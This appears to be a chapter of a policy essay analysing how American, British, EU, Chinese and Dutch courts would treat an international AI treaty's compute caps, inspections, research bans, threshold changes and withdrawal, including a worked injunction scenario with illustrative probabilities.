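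Courts may also read an implementing statute narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention for putting irritant chemicals on the car and doorknob of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court found no clear sign that Congress meant the law to cover such a local crime. An AI statute would need clear wording if Congress wanted it to reach a hobbyist with 17 H100s as well as a company with 100,000.

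### Foreign inspectors in private buildings

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people against unreasonable searches. The United States had to reconcile this protection with the Chemical Weapons Convention when it joined, because the treaty allows international inspectors into private chemical plants.

The US Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 with 28 conditions, one of which requires the government to get a warrant when an owner refuses entry. A routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, which a judge can issue without any suspicion of the owner if the visit follows a neutral inspection plan. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

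Routine visits to declared data centres could work in the same way. Challenge inspections would be harder to fit into the 24-hour deadline in MIRI's draft. An American judge who saw only a summary of Chinese intelligence might find no probable cause, and the government would then have to refuse an inspection it had promised. Congress could require companies to accept inspections as a condition of owning a large cluster. That would cover registered owners, but not the owner of a secret cluster, who would never have agreed to inspections.

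The convention also shows how much a legislature can change a treaty's effect when implementing it. Congress passed the implementing statute 18 months after the Senate's vote, and inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in May 2000, three years after the convention took effect. The statute lets the president refuse any inspection he thinks may threaten national security, and it forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. If an AI statute contained the same exemption, a president could close any data centre to inspectors without asking a court.

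Chip owners could also sue for compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court applied this to movable goods in a 2015 case about raisins. Seizing a million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion. Under MIRI's draft, owners would keep their chips but house them in monitored buildings, so their claim would be weaker. In 2021 the Court held that a rule letting union organisers onto farms was a taking, but said that health and safety inspections generally are not. Foreign inspectors who live at a data centre do not clearly fit either description. These claims threaten a treaty less than the others do, because courts normally award compensation instead of blocking the measure.

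### Bans on research and publication

An American court would be more likely to strike down the research ban than any other part of MIRI's draft treaty. Mark and Scher examined how laws requiring companies to get approval before they train or release a model would fare in court, and how laws making dangerous research secret would fare. Scher also helped draft the treaty.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, but not its weights. Engineers write algorithms as text and discuss them with each other, whereas the weights are numbers that instruct a machine. The distinction draws on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that kept him from publishing an encryption program. That case does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. If they are right, a limit on training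 runs would be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, because it restricts what a company does with its chips and not what anyone may write.

A ban on publishing research is a prior restraint, which means it stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop *The New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

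The government did better in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to print an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. In March, a federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication, reasoning that a nuclear war would end everything, including free speech. In September, another Wisconsin publication, the newspaper *Press Connection*, printed a letter with similar information. The government then dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the injunction.

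The government would find it harder to justify in court a ban on publishing an algorithm than a ban on publishing the design of a bomb. In the hydrogen bomb case, it could point to what such weapons had already done. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet been shown to cause comparable destruction, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even one to human survival. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the government more evidence, but it did not do irreparable damage to the nation. The government would also have to show that a particular paper brought superintelligence closer. Nobody could prove this about an article on a more efficient way to train models, even if it brought superintelligence a few weeks closer.

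Secrecy is easier to defend in court when people accept it in return for a benefit. *Article VIII* notes that American officials have placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. Congress could similarly make secrecy a condition of research grants or of using monitored chips, but a researcher who needed neither could still publish.

A permit system is more likely than a ban to survive a lawsuit, even if judges treat it as a limit on speech. The law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. MIRI's permits would not meet these requirements, because the paper by Scher and colleagues sets no deadline for the two inspectors and an American court could not order the Chinese inspector to explain a refusal. Congress could fix part of this by giving the final decision to an American official, but China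 would then have less control over what it had bargained for.

Judges have also accepted national security arguments about harms that had not yet happened. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to show that the groups were about to attack the United States. In January 2025 the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and unanimously upheld the law. Both cases offer more support for a law against releasing models that could assist with biological weapons than for one based on the risk of losing control of AI, which Mark and Scher think some judges would find too abstract.

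If courts upheld the compute cap but struck down the research ban, American scientists could keep publishing better training methods while the Chinese government suppressed such research in China. China might conclude that it alone was following the harder part of the agreement. Chinese laboratories could read the American papers, so China would not fall far behind. But the cap would become less effective as quickly as if nobody had restricted research.

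### When the parties lower a threshold

Scher and colleagues expect the parties to change the FLOP thresholds after the agreement takes effect, but such a change might have no legal force in the United States. The closest precedent is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

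The protocol banned the pesticide methyl bromide from 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. At a meeting in 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced and the rest would come from existing stocks. They also attached conditions, including that each country should take account of its stocks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, sued because the American stockpile appeared to be at least as large as the whole allocation, which would have made new production unnecessary.

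The D.C. Circuit ruled against the group, holding that decisions the parties make after ratification are not law in the United States and that other countries can enforce them only by negotiation. The judges gave the example of a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany. If diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, the judges reasoned, nobody would think that American drivers had to obey it. The judges also saw serious constitutional problems in letting an international meeting make American law, but did not have to resolve them. Cotter (2008) argues in the Wisconsin International Law Journal that the ruling itself violates the separation of powers.

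Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited". The protocol also has a procedure for formal "adjustments", which take effect without a new ratification. The court treated these differently because Congress had written them into the Clean Air Act in advance. For methyl bromide, however, Congress tied the EPA to the phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and forbade anything stricter. An AI statute could follow either example:

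| What Congress writes | What happens when the parties lower the cap from $10^{24}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP |
|---|---|
| A fixed figure of $10^{24}$ | American law stays the same until Congress amends it |
| Whatever figure the parties adopt | The new cap applies at once, but companies can argue that Congress gave lawmaking power to foreigners |
| A US agency may lower the cap for stated reasons, including a decision by the parties | The new cap applies when the agency has made a valid rule |

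The last option is probably the safest in court, but it could be slow. Mark and Scher describe an ordinary American rule on a major subject as needing up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. At 240 days in total, and with training methods becoming three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of

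$$3^{240/365} \approx 2.1$$

before the new cap took effect. In the paper's version of MIRI's draft, an emergency change that the council did not confirm would expire after 30 days, long before an ordinary rule was ready.

Asking companies for information on a new standard form could require the agency to get a separate approval. The steps Mark and Scher list take 208 days, followed by a final review of up to 60 days. Rules about military or foreign affairs are exempt from public comment, and agencies can skip it in an emergency. Courts accepted this for security rules on pilots' licences in 2003, more than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a company could dispute whether an emergency existed, so Mark and Scher want Congress to write the exemptions into the statute.

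These rules favour those who want a weaker treaty. If an agency lowers the cap without clear authority from Congress, a company can sue and will probably win. If the agency ignores a decision to lower the cap, a campaign group that sues will probably lose, as the Natural Resources Defense Council did.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Other legal systems divide these powers differently:

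| | How a treaty takes effect at home | What a company could challenge |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministers ratify after Parliament has had 21 sitting days to object; only an act of Parliament changes domestic law | Ministers' decisions and regulations; courts cannot strike down an act |
| European Union | The Council concludes the treaty, usually with the European Parliament's consent, and it binds EU institutions and member states | EU measures, including laws that breach fundamental rights |
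| China | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties; the constitution does not state their rank in domestic law | Some individual decisions by officials, but not general rules or acts of state in defence and foreign affairs |

Among democracies, British courts would be the least likely to block an AI treaty, because Parliament can pass any law it likes. European courts have more power, but a member state or an EU institution can ask the Court of Justice in advance whether a planned treaty is compatible with EU law. If the court finds that it isn't, the EU cannot conclude the treaty unless governments change its text or the EU's founding treaties. American federal courts do not give advance opinions.

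In 1999 the Court of Justice refused to test EU laws against the rules of the World Trade Organization, partly because the EU's main trading partners did not let their own courts do this. If only European judges enforced the rules this way, the Court reasoned, EU negotiators would have less room for manoeuvre than their counterparts. The same reasoning would apply to an AI treaty that Chinese and American courts did not enforce directly.

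In China, a laboratory would have almost no chance of getting an injunction against a training cap, and a citizen would have no better chance of making the government keep one.

### Suits to make a government comply

The best-known success is the Urgenda case in the Netherlands. Urgenda, an environmental group, sued the government over its climate policy, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered it to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government roughly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions. The judges relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which Dutch courts apply directly. They used the climate treaties mainly as evidence of how much a responsible government should do.

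In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel, partly because of the Arms Trade Treaty. The Supreme Court later left the decision to the minister but ordered him to reconsider the licence. A Dutch group could make the same argument if the government approved sales of chipmaking machines that an AI treaty forbade. Because ASML, which makes such machines, is Dutch, a ruling against the sales could affect countries far from the Netherlands. But Urgenda first won its climate case against the Dutch government in 2015 and waited four more years for the final judgment. A ruling that slow would come far too late to stop a shipment.

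American courts have been more reluctant to give such orders. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), conservation groups relied on a statute that required sanctions against countries whose whaling undermined an international agreement. Japan had exceeded its quota, but the US government agreed not to impose sanctions in return for Japan's promise to stop commercial whaling later. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but ruled by five votes to four that the statute left the government free to make this deal. If Congress wanted sanctions for violating an AI treaty to be automatic, it would have to pass a statute that didn't give the president that choice.

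An American group would also need to establish standing by showing that the violation harms its members. In the methyl bromide case, experts estimated each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the extra production at between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000. That implied two to four additional cases among the group's nearly half a million members, which the D.C. Circuit accepted as enough. Nobody can calculate how much one illegal training run adds to the risk of catastrophe, and the Supreme Court has since become stricter about claims based on future harm. An employee fired for reporting a violation could show harm more easily.

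Congress could let citizens sue companies that exceed the treaty's cap, as it has let them sue polluters since 1970. Plaintiffs would still need standing and evidence that only inspectors or insiders are likely to have. But they could sue if an administration that disliked the treaty stopped enforcing it against companies it favored.

### Suits to stop a withdrawal

The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. When President Carter decided to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but no five justices agreed on a reason. Four thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not decide. A fifth thought the suit came too early, because Congress as a whole had not opposed the president. In 2002 a federal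 judge dismissed a similar suit by 32 members of the House over the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

Congress would have a stronger case against a president's withdrawal if it had already passed a law restricting it. Since 2023 a statute has barred the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though nobody has tested it in court. Another statute required 120 days' notice to Congress before a withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The first Trump administration ignored that requirement in 2020, and its lawyers called it unconstitutional. Even if the president wanted to stay in a treaty, Congress could override it with a later statute. In his opinion on methyl bromide, Judge Edwards quoted an earlier ruling that "Congress can denounce treaties if it sees fit to do so".

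Courts elsewhere have ruled that governments need parliament's approval to withdraw from treaties. In October 2016 the South African government gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. The High Court in Pretoria ruled the following February that the government should have obtained parliament's approval first, and the government revoked the notice in March. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that ministers could not start the process of leaving the European Union without an act of Parliament, because leaving would remove rights that people had under domestic law.

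Both courts ruled only on who had the power to withdraw, and Britain still left once Parliament had agreed. The delay could still be useful in an AI treaty, since a government that had to win a vote could not leave by surprise. However, the rulings would do less to reassure China, because American courts have been the least willing to intervene.

### One injunction, and how it looks from Beijing

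Suppose an AI treaty is in force and Congress has written its cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP into a statute. The treaty's technical staff learn of a much more efficient training method and lower the cap to $10^{23}$. An American agency issues an emergency rule to match. A laboratory with 10,000 H100s in a monitored data centre had planned a run of $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. It sues, arguing that the statute gives the agency no power to go below the figure Congress chose and that the treaty staff's decision is not American law.

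The laboratory asks for a temporary restraining order. The judge has to consider how likely the laboratory is to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, how the harm to each side compares, and what the public interest requires. After the methyl bromide ruling, the laboratory has a good argument on the law. The judge suspends the rule for 14 days, the usual maximum for an order of this kind before any extension. The laboratory's chips need only

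$$\frac{5 \times 10^{23}}{10{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14})} = 125{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 35\ \text{hours}.$$

It could finish the run nine times before the order expired. The Chinese inspector in the building could refuse to sign the permit, but no American official could stop the run under the new cap. If the government won on appeal a month later, the model would already exist. In the tariff litigation, by contrast, the government kept its measure in force while the case went through three courts, and importers who won could ask for refunds.

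International law treats the acts of a country's courts as acts of the state, so under the Vienna Convention the ruling would not excuse the United States. The run would be a violation, probably one serious enough to let China suspend the treaty. If the laboratory obtained the order but did not train anything, China's case would be weaker, because the United States would only have failed to forbid a run that never took place.

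China would then have to decide whether the American government had lost by accident or on purpose. Imagine that Chinese officials had thought there was a 10% chance that Washington wanted to cheat. They assume that a cheating government would lose such a case 80% of the time, because it would barely defend the rule, and that an honest one would lose 30% of the time. After the injunction, the chance that Washington is cheating becomes

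$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 23\%.$$

China's confidence in American compliance has fallen from 90% to 77%. In the stag hunt described earlier, a country needed 60% confidence to keep complying when each side lost 4 units from the race, but 80% when each lost 3. The same court order could therefore end the treaty or leave it intact, depending on how dangerous China thinks the race is.

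The American government could repair some of the damage by telling China about the lawsuit on the first day, seeking an emergency appeal and asking the judge to put any new weights under the inspectors' control until the case ended. If an honest government would do all this 90% of the time and a cheating one only 20%, the suspicion would fall to about 6%, lower than before the lawsuit. All these percentages are invented, but the example suggests that a treaty should specify what a government must do when its own courts suspend a limit. The treaty could also require the affected chips to stay off until the appeal ends. Congress would have to put that requirement into the statute, or the judge could set it aside as well.

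### Do courts make a democracy's promise firmer?

Critics such as Dodge and Hochberg are right about private companies. If Congress passed a clear compute cap, a large American company would probably obey it, because its executives could be prosecuted for breaking it. The cap would also have a good chance of surviving a constitutional challenge.

The critics' argument is much weaker for the American government itself. Courts did not make the United States carry out the judgment in Medellín's case, meet the conditions on methyl bromide, punish Japan for whaling or keep the treaty with Taiwan. Courts cannot easily make a president enforce a statute either. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement. Simmons's finding that human rights treaties work best where citizens can press their own claims is of little help here, because an AI treaty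 would give individuals few rights to claim.

A company that loses money because of a limit can easily show harm. Litigation in the United States is therefore more likely to loosen an AI treaty than to tighten it, with the research ban and later changes to the thresholds at greatest risk. For China, the problem with an American promise would be that Washington might sincerely intend to comply and be unable to, which is nearly the opposite of the problem Dodge and Hochberg describe. American negotiators have sometimes stated this risk openly. When the United States joined the Genocide Convention in the 1980s, it added a reservation that nothing in the treaty required any action its Constitution prohibited. Several European governments objected that they could not tell what the United States had agreed to.

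The United States could remove some of this uncertainty before ratifying. Congress could pass the implementing statute first, delay its effect, and send every challenge to one court with a short deadline. It did something similar with TikTok, and the Supreme Court ruled less than nine months after the president signed the law. China would know which limits had survived in court before either country gave anything up. The two governments could drop or rewrite the limits that had failed, which would be much easier than arguing about a breach after the treaty was in force. A later change to the thresholds could still be challenged in court, but if the statute had already survived, the dispute would mostly be about whether the agency had followed it.
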